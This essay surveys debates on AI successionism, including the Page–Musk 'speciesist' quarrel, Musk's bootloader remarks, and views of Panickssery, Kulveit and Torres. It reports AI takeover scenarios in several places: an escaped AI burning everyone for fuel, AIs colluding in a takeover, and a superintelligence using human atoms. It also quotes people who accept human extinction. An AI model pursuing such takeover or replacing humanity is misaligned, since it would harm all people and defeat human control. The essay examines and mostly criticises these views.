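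Hanson does believe something like that. He expects AIs to think roughly as humans do because they will have to fit into human jobs, and he expects laws and social pressure to restrain them as they restrain people. Carlsmith thinks Hanson hasn't argued for this well enough, because an AI that fits into the economy need not share human values, and the law may not protect people once AIs have most of the hard power. One of Carlsmith's readers gave another reason for optimism. AIs may never unite against humans, just as clever people have never united against everyone else, and an AI planning a takeover would risk exposure every time it recruited another AI.

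Carlsmith takes more seriously Hanson's argument that human values would keep changing even without AI. On this argument, if people in the distant future will have values that horrify us anyway, we have no reason to fear only AI. Carlsmith admits he is somewhat uncomfortable with trying to control what future generations value. But if their values would horrify us even after full reflection, he thinks that is a reason to want more control over the future, not to worry less about AI.

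Alexander ends by arguing that a successor he would be comfortable with "won't appear by default". He says that making a successor to be proud of takes the same work as making one that can be trusted with decisions about humanity's fate. Developers who wanted a peaceful and curious successor would need a way to give an AI those qualities and check that it had them. Alignment researchers are trying to find something very close to this, so Page ought to want alignment research as much as Musk does. The overlap is not complete, because an AI could have excellent values and still feel nothing, and alignment research would not necessarily reveal that.

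Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares also combine hope for AI with fear of it. In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they endorse one day building minds that surpass humanity, but call wiping out humanity "a grotesque tragedy in its own right". Soares's *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* includes a dialogue in which an AI escapes and burns everyone for fuel just as someone says it is implausible that its values would be simple.

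### Preferring one's own kind

In *Why I am not a successionist*, Nina Panickssery opposes succession because she prefers her own kind, as she prefers her own family. She would not choose to have her relatives killed or sterilized so that smarter, kinder, happier people could take their place. Her objection therefore does not depend on what AIs turn out to be like. People often ask her why anything valuable should require "biological meat-humans", and she agrees that such a requirement would be hard to justify.

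This directly challenges Shiller's claim that people could lose little by being replaced. Someone who wants human grandchildren, and wants them to have grandchildren too, loses a great deal if humanity dwindles away, even peacefully. Musk's reply that he was pro-human is a similar defense, in that he admits the preference and does not think it is a fault.

Panickssery rejects choosing human extinction because the successor would be better, but she accepts very gradual change in which each generation comes from the last and endorses the next, as when apes evolved into humans. She contrasts this with an imagined case in which chimps raise llamas for meat, until the llamas become clever and good, peacefully sterilize the chimps and take over the planet. She might accept a faithful, sped-up simulation of her family's descendants, provided everyone in it lived a full life. If human extinction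 were nearly inevitable, she would also think it worth trying to build a worthy successor.

Shiller anticipates this kind of resistance and calls it understandable, but he notes that similar attachments lead people to favor their own sex or race, and he asks readers to set them aside. One commenter on Panickssery's post likewise argued that people don't have to endorse their innate urges, giving as an example his own hardwired urge to hurt people who oppose him, which he works hard to suppress. He added that people can love beings who are not their kin, and that he would want to meet a successor and see whether it gave him the joy he feels watching a child play. Another reader answered that love of family, unlike aggression, usually does not sabotage a person's other goals.

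Critics of similar defenses have also argued that if humans may favor their own kind without giving a reason, AIs could presumably do the same and take the universe for themselves. They add that some people feel no closer to humans living 10,000 years from now than to AIs of that time.

Whether Panickssery's preference for humans is defensible depends largely on whether humanity is more like a family or more like a race. Most humans are strangers to her, which makes the comparison with race hard to dismiss. But racial preference is at its worst when people use it to justify harming others who already exist, and declining to build a replacement for humanity harms nobody who exists. Her preference is therefore a respectable reason not to create successors, though it would be a much poorer excuse for mistreating digital minds once they exist.

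### Why the view might appeal to people who build AI

In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Jan Kulveit (2025) asks why successionism spreads, whether or not it is true. Kulveit argues that people who know the arguments that AI could end in disaster, but work to speed it up anyway, still want to think of themselves as good. This causes cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that clash, and ideas that relieve it tend to catch on. Other pressures add to the discomfort, such as sadness at becoming obsolete, dread of extinction, the wish to be on the winning side of history, and a long habit of assuming that technology makes life better. Successionism relieves the discomfort because people who believe that AI is humanity's rightful heir can keep building it and feel like heroes.

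Kulveit thinks that people assemble the ideology from ideas already in circulation, such as "Don't be speciesist." Many people in the West grew up admiring civil-rights activists, so it is easy to make the defense of humanity sound like bigotry. Page's insult fits this description well, and so does Page himself, since he was running Google at the time. But nobody has reported that he felt the discomfort that the ideology is supposed to relieve. If he was already nearly certain of a good outcome, as Tegmark says, he had little discomfort to relieve. One of Kulveit's readers made this objection about successionists in general, suggesting that most of them never seriously consider the dangers and so never fear them.

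Even a correct explanation of why people hold a belief does not show that the belief is false. A man may believe his daughter is innocent because he could not bear the alternative, and she may still be innocent, but his motive makes his confidence weaker evidence. Similarly, if Kulveit is right, the fact that clever people in AI laboratories find succession attractive is weak evidence in its favor, but Shiller's argument is no better or worse than it was before.

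The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected in the comments that it is bad form to explain opponents' views psychologically before answering their arguments, and that someone could write much the same post about AI safety. Kulveit replied that he had similar concerns about the spread of belief in AI doom, and had notes for a post on it. Another reader wondered whether being almost certain of doom is also comforting, because then no one can be blamed for not trying hard enough. A reader with some sympathy for succession said he had no such guilt to relieve, since he does not work in AI.

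Kulveit defended his approach by saying that ethics and long-range forecasting are so hard that people can find profound-sounding reasons for almost anything. He added that almost no philosophers endorse the forms of successionism he describes. At least one philosopher, Shiller, has defended a version of it at length in the journal *Bioethics*, though that version is gentler than most of Kulveit's examples.

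Kulveit includes some direct counter-arguments in an appendix. He argues that successionists often defend the modest claim that some form of succession might someday be desirable, then act as if they had shown that whatever succession is likely to happen will be good. He also argues that most humans want their children to inherit the future, so bringing about succession would probably require force or trickery.

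### Page's words under two assumptions

Shiller and Hanson defend the general idea, not Page himself. A commenter on LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss AI risk, defended Page by suggesting that he had probably assumed the successors would have everything people value about humanity, and had not thought his position through. The commenter considered it close to self-contradictory not to care whether one's successors are conscious, and thought Page was smart enough to see this with more thought. He also wanted to avoid treating people as enemies when they might be persuaded. Another commenter replied that Hanson and Beff Jezos have held such views for years, and that he could readily believe Page did too.

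The charitable reading fits Tegmark's report that Page was almost certain of a good outcome, but it fits less well with Page reportedly calling machine consciousness a red herring.

Suppose first that AIs will certainly be conscious and benign. Digital life would then be a "desirable next step" in much the way a new generation of children is, and Musk would have no massacre to fear. If his only remaining objection were that the newcomers were digital, "speciesist" would be a fair description. Even "fine as long as AI survives" could be meant as consolation that, if humans died out for some other reason, at least somebody would be left to enjoy the universe. Panickssery says she would understand that sentiment. The remaining dispute is moral. Panickssery thinks it would be a serious loss if humans peacefully dwindled away, and Shiller thinks it would not.

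The view is harder to defend if AIs may be neither conscious nor benign. A commenter on *Unpicking Extinction* quotes Yudkowsky's prediction that the AI that wipes us out "will not want other happy minds around, or even to become happy itself", though the commenter had never come across his reasons for it. If there is even a fair chance that he is right, calling digital life desirable amounts to recommending a gamble, and "fine as long as AI survives" would apply even to a galaxy full of paperclips. The charge of speciesism would not fit either, because someone who objects to an unfeeling machine killing everyone could object just as strongly if the victims were dolphins or digital minds.

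Musk's question about why Page was confident was mostly factual. "Speciesist" is a moral criticism and does not answer that question.

But better forecasts would not end the disagreement, because it is partly moral. Suppose someone thinks that a universe of happy digital minds would be twice as good as a secure human future, and that one of unfeeling machines would be worth nothing. Even with no attachment to humanity, that person should refuse the gamble if the chance of happy minds is below one half. That chance is a factual matter, even if it is hard to estimate, but "twice as good" is a moral judgment. So is the decision to count only outcomes, which leaves out the rights Alexander cares about and Panickssery's preference for her own kind.

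## Musk's own words about AI succession, and the dispute over who counts as a successionist

People who tell the Page story usually cast Musk as humanity's defender, and Musk has encouraged them. In 2023 he told the television host Tucker Carlson "I'm fully a speciesist", and O'Neill (2023) welcomed the remark in *Like Elon Musk, I'm a speciesist and proud of it*. A year later, Faithwire (2024) reported, he told the psychologist Jordan Peterson that he was "a speciesist in favor of humans instead of machines". But for more than a decade he has also described humanity as a small program that exists to start up a much bigger one, and in October 2026 he seemed to stop minding that role.

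### The bootloader posts

On 3 August 2014, a year before the Napa Valley party, Musk tweeted, "Hope we're not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", and added that this was "increasingly probable". A bootloader is the program that gets a computer ready for its main software when someone switches it on. On 2 April 2025 he wrote that humanity "increasingly appears" to be one. In Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man*, Ginevra Davis quotes both posts and takes the second as a sign that Musk had given up trying to secure a human future, but also hears some awe in it.

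By 2025 the hope had gone, but Musk had not yet said anything approving. He did on 5 October 2026, after another X user remarked that he was already calling it "SI" in 2014. Musk replied that propagating superintelligence to the stars "is a great success condition for a biological bootloader".

The philosopher Émile Torres collects some of the reactions to Musk's post in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (2026). Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, found the post terrifying and wrote that Musk "is ready to replace humans with machines". Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, thought Musk had stopped hiding his aims and that his "endgame is finally clear". Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, wrote that Musk "has claimed we are building a successor species" and had suggested that AI models are moral patients. Ball then asked the investor Marc Andreessen and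 another user whether they believed Musk was right.

"Successor species" is Ball's phrase. Musk didn't mention in his post what happens to people once superintelligence leaves Earth, and he called its spread "a" success condition, which leaves room for others. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) gave the post a milder reading, in which humanity's success could include spreading superintelligence beyond Earth and Musk remained worried about AI safety.

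Marcus would not accept that. He wrote that "Bootloaders exist to be replaced", in a post that *The Profoundly Dangerous Intersection of AI Welfare and Utilitarian Ethics* (Torres, 2026) quotes. This is wrong about computers. Davis notes that a bootloader is not necessarily deleted after it loads the operating system. It stops being active, and the computer normally needs it again at the next start. So the metaphor implies that humans will lose control of events, which Marcus has good reason to dislike, but it leaves open whether humans survive.

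### What Musk told Isaacson and Tablet

Musk spoke with his biographer, Walter Isaacson, on the first episode of Isaacson's podcast *The Builders*. The News International's *Elon Musk to share key message on solving US national debt* (2026) announced the episode for 20 October. English-language previews, such as Allen's *Musk tells Isaacson "AI and robots" will need to fix deficit* (2026), focused on the budget. Huxiu published an edited Chinese translation of the parts about superintelligence, which conveys the general meaning of Musk's answers but not his exact English.

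Isaacson asked Musk whether superintelligence would be in charge. Musk did not want to call it servitude, but he said people would completely lose the ability to give orders to a system thousands or millions of times more intelligent than they are. He said it might not care to rule humans and would probably treat them as people treat chimpanzees in a nature reserve, drawing a boundary and leaving them alone. He said the threat to human existence was still real, but nobody could stop the race alone, and he preferred taking part to watching.

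Musk's hope rests on developers building AI that seeks the truth and is curious about the universe. He thinks such an AI would find a human civilization on several planets far more interesting than a dead and empty cosmos. That is a weak guarantee, because a superintelligence could make other things from the same matter, and some of them might interest it more than humans do. Curiosity also doesn't make anyone kind. Scientists have kept chimpanzees in laboratories because they were curious about them. Musk now has to explain his own confidence, as he kept asking Page to do in 2015, and this answer would probably not have satisfied him then.

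On 1 December Musk told the Page story again on Tablet magazine's podcast. In Huxiu's translation, which is also edited, he recalled that he and Page had discussed AI dozens of times, perhaps hundreds. By his account, they fell out at his birthday party in Napa Valley, in front of many friends. Musk said they had to make sure that humans would still exist, and not only machine consciousness. Page called him a speciesist, and Musk asked which team Page was on.

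This version again places the quarrel at the party, where other guests could have heard it, whereas The Ringer's reporter wrote that Musk placed it at Page's home when he testified in April. It omits the line about human extinction being "fine as long as AI survives," although an editor may have cut it. Musk says only that the man in charge of Google did not seem to care whether humanity survived, which is his impression of Page and not a quotation.

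The interviewer then asked whether it would be a tragedy or a law of nature if humans were only a bootloader. Musk said digital intelligence would eventually exceed biological intelligence by a factor of millions or more, even if there were trillions of people, but he did not think humans should therefore disappear. He said nobody yet knows how robust digital minds are, while humans have proved hardy on Earth, so people should remain as a last safety net. In its summary of the interview, the Chinese news portal Ifeng reported him saying that the chance of superintelligence killing all or nearly all of humanity was not zero.

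The safety-net argument is an odd defense of humanity. It holds only until digital minds prove reliable, and someone who cared only about AI could accept it, much as a computer's owner keeps the bootloader in case of a crash. But Musk also spoke of people as valuable for their own sake. The future he likes best is the one in Iain Banks's Culture novels, where superintelligent machines look after humans and help them flourish. He also praised the idea of giving AI the goal of maximizing everyone's freedom of action.

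Musk still wanted humans to survive, so he was not a successionist in December. He may have been repairing the damage from October, but he had been calling himself pro-human for years before anyone criticized him over the bootloader. Unlike before, he now expects AI to run things and sounds fairly cheerful about it.

His treatment of an employee supports the same conclusion. Michael Druggan, who worked at Musk's company xAI, argued on X in 2025 that people should build a "worthy successor", and that if this superintelligence took the atoms in human bodies to build data centers, people should "accept that fate". According to Torres, Musk fired him soon after learning of the post. Torres quotes no explanation from Musk, and an employer may fire someone for embarrassing the company without caring much about the philosophy. Still, the firing is better evidence than another interview, and Torres,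 who reports it, is a critic with no wish to flatter Musk.

### Torres's objection to the word "successionism"

The day after the bootloader post, Torres (2026) published a related complaint, *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*. Torres objects to the term, which Sigal Samuel had used in Vox and the statistician Olle Häggström had recently discussed in a Substack essay. Torres worries that readers of such pieces will think AI successionists are the only people in Silicon Valley whose plans would end our species.

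In Torres's account, successionists want to build autonomous AIs that displace people "like an invasive species let loose on an island". Many others in the industry reject this. They want transformed humans to inherit the future, after merging with machines or uploading their minds to computers. Torres calls both groups pro-extinctionist, because in both cases posthumans would take over and *Homo sapiens* would disappear.

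One example is Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. He has argued that people can survive superintelligence only by merging with machines, and he signed up with a company that proposes to preserve his brain for uploading. Another is Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who has written that digital human minds "might someday help humanity transcend its physical limitations", though he also warns of risks.

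In *The Media Is Failing Us*, Torres (2026) reports having been an active member for ten years of what Torres now calls the TESCREAL movement. The acronym stands for a group of Silicon Valley ideologies, the first of which is transhumanism. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, questions whether that label is informative, and the same question applies to "pro-extinctionist". Torres concedes that Amodei would probably never say in public that our species should die out. In Truthdig's *A Tale of Two Extinctions*, Torres also admits that many of those given the label would vehemently reject it and say they care deeply about avoiding human extinction.

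Torres is classifying people by what Torres thinks their plans would lead to, not by what they want. That can be fair. Someone who drains a lake will kill the fish, even if he says he is fond of them. But the consequence has to be nearly certain, and Torres needs an argument that it is.

### Whether humans could live alongside posthumans

Torres uses "coexistence view" for the position that posthumans should exist but should not replace us, and calls it totally implausible. Torres argues that if posthumans ran the world, ordinary people would be useless to them in science, business and politics, yet would keep using resources that posthumans could put to what they thought were better purposes. On this view, posthumans would have no reason to keep us, and we would soon die out. Torres adds that some might see an ethical reason to get rid of us, and quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky wondering aloud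 whether humans are "kind of too sad in some ways" to keep around. Yudkowsky is a poor example of this, since he and Nate Soares call the destruction of humanity a grotesque tragedy.

People could be useless and still be wanted. Families spend a great deal on grandparents with advanced dementia, and governments protect wilderness that they could mine. Whether the strong keep the weak depends on what the strong care about. At least at first, uploaded humans would have parents and friends who had chosen to remain biological. Torres's argument is therefore weakest against the people Torres wants to add to the list of extinctionists, and stronger against AIs that have no such ties.

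It also grows stronger with time. Affection may not last for thousands of years, and a single expanding group that felt none could be enough. Hardly anyone has wanted to exterminate chimpanzees, but people have cleared a great deal of their forest. This makes Musk's nature reserve less comforting. "Totally implausible" is still too strong, because the danger is serious but not certain.

People who hope for aligned AI reply that its builders can influence what powerful AIs will care about. In an open letter to the psychologist Steven Pinker, which Torres quotes, Scott Alexander says he wants scientists to have the time and resources to solve the alignment problem. He thinks a permanent ban on smarter-than-human AI would condemn people to "a permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave". If alignment succeeded, AIs would value humans and protect them even if humans were of no use to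 them. Torres's argument about resources applies only if alignment fails or wears off, which it might.

As Torres describes the plan that Alexander supports, people willingly hand all power to AIs they have come to trust. A critic can object to that loss of control without calling it extinction.

People who want enhancement instead reply that changing is not dying. When the columnist Ross Douthat asked the investor Peter Thiel whether the human race should survive, Thiel hesitated for some time before saying yes. *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Torres, 2025) recounts that he wants technology to transform people radically, but would "rather have my body" than become a program that simulates him. If people became immortal by stages, *Homo sapiens* might end as a biological category without anyone dying. Nina Panickssery, who opposes succession, accepts gradual change of roughly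 this kind.

Uploading is harder to defend. Torres argues that it would not preserve the person. Someone could copy an uploaded mind, and if one of the two copies then died, the same person would be both alive and dead, which makes no sense. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci calls uploading a technologically sophisticated form of suicide. If that is right, a species that uploaded itself would have killed itself and left simulations behind, and the difference between transformation and displacement would matter very little. An advocate could answer that the puzzle shows only that two copies cannot both be identical to the original, and that the continuation of one's memories and character may be all anyone should want from survival. Philosophers have not settled this question, and Torres's case for classing uploaders with successionists depends more on it than on the argument about resources.

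### Where Page falls

Musk's accounts of Page's view put Page on both sides of Torres's distinction. According to Faithwire, Musk told Peterson in 2024 that Page expected everyone to eventually upload their minds to computers and live on as robots, though Musk added "if I'm not misspeaking". Peterson saw little difference between that and the death of humanity. Torres, however, would class it as transformation, and it fits the Times report that Page expected humans to merge with machines. In the future Musk described in his testimony two years later, humans are dead and the AI is separate from them. If the 2024 version is accurate, Page may not have been an AI successionist, even though he is the standard example of one.

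Torres's broader label covers both Page and Musk. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* names Page among powerful people in technology who are untroubled by human extinction or hope to bring it about. Jacobin (2025), presenting Torres's views, put Musk among those who see the replacement of humans by digital posthumans as progress, eleven months before the bootloader post. For Torres, then, Musk was not defending humanity against Page in their Napa Valley quarrel. Torres wrote in December that Musk now "seems to share the very same view" as Druggan, which is hard to reconcile with what Musk had just told Tablet.

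Even without Torres's label, Musk and Page now seem less clearly divided. They disagreed about whether people should survive and whether people should try to stay in charge, and many people in AI give different answers to the two questions. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes an employee of a large AI laboratory who expects a hopefully benevolent AI to rule humanity forever. He does not prefer this outcome, but he thinks it is much better than everyone dying. Musk's position in his autumn interviews is close to that. He now agrees with much of what Tegmark heard from Page, including that intelligence will spread through space in mostly digital form and that people will not be able to hold it back.

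If Page was as indifferent to human extinction as Musk says, he and Panickssery still differ on it, with Page at one end of the range of views and Panickssery near the other. The only evidence used to place Page there is Musk's account. Druggan is a better-documented example because he accepted extinction in writing, but he is much less well known than Page, a co-founder of Google.
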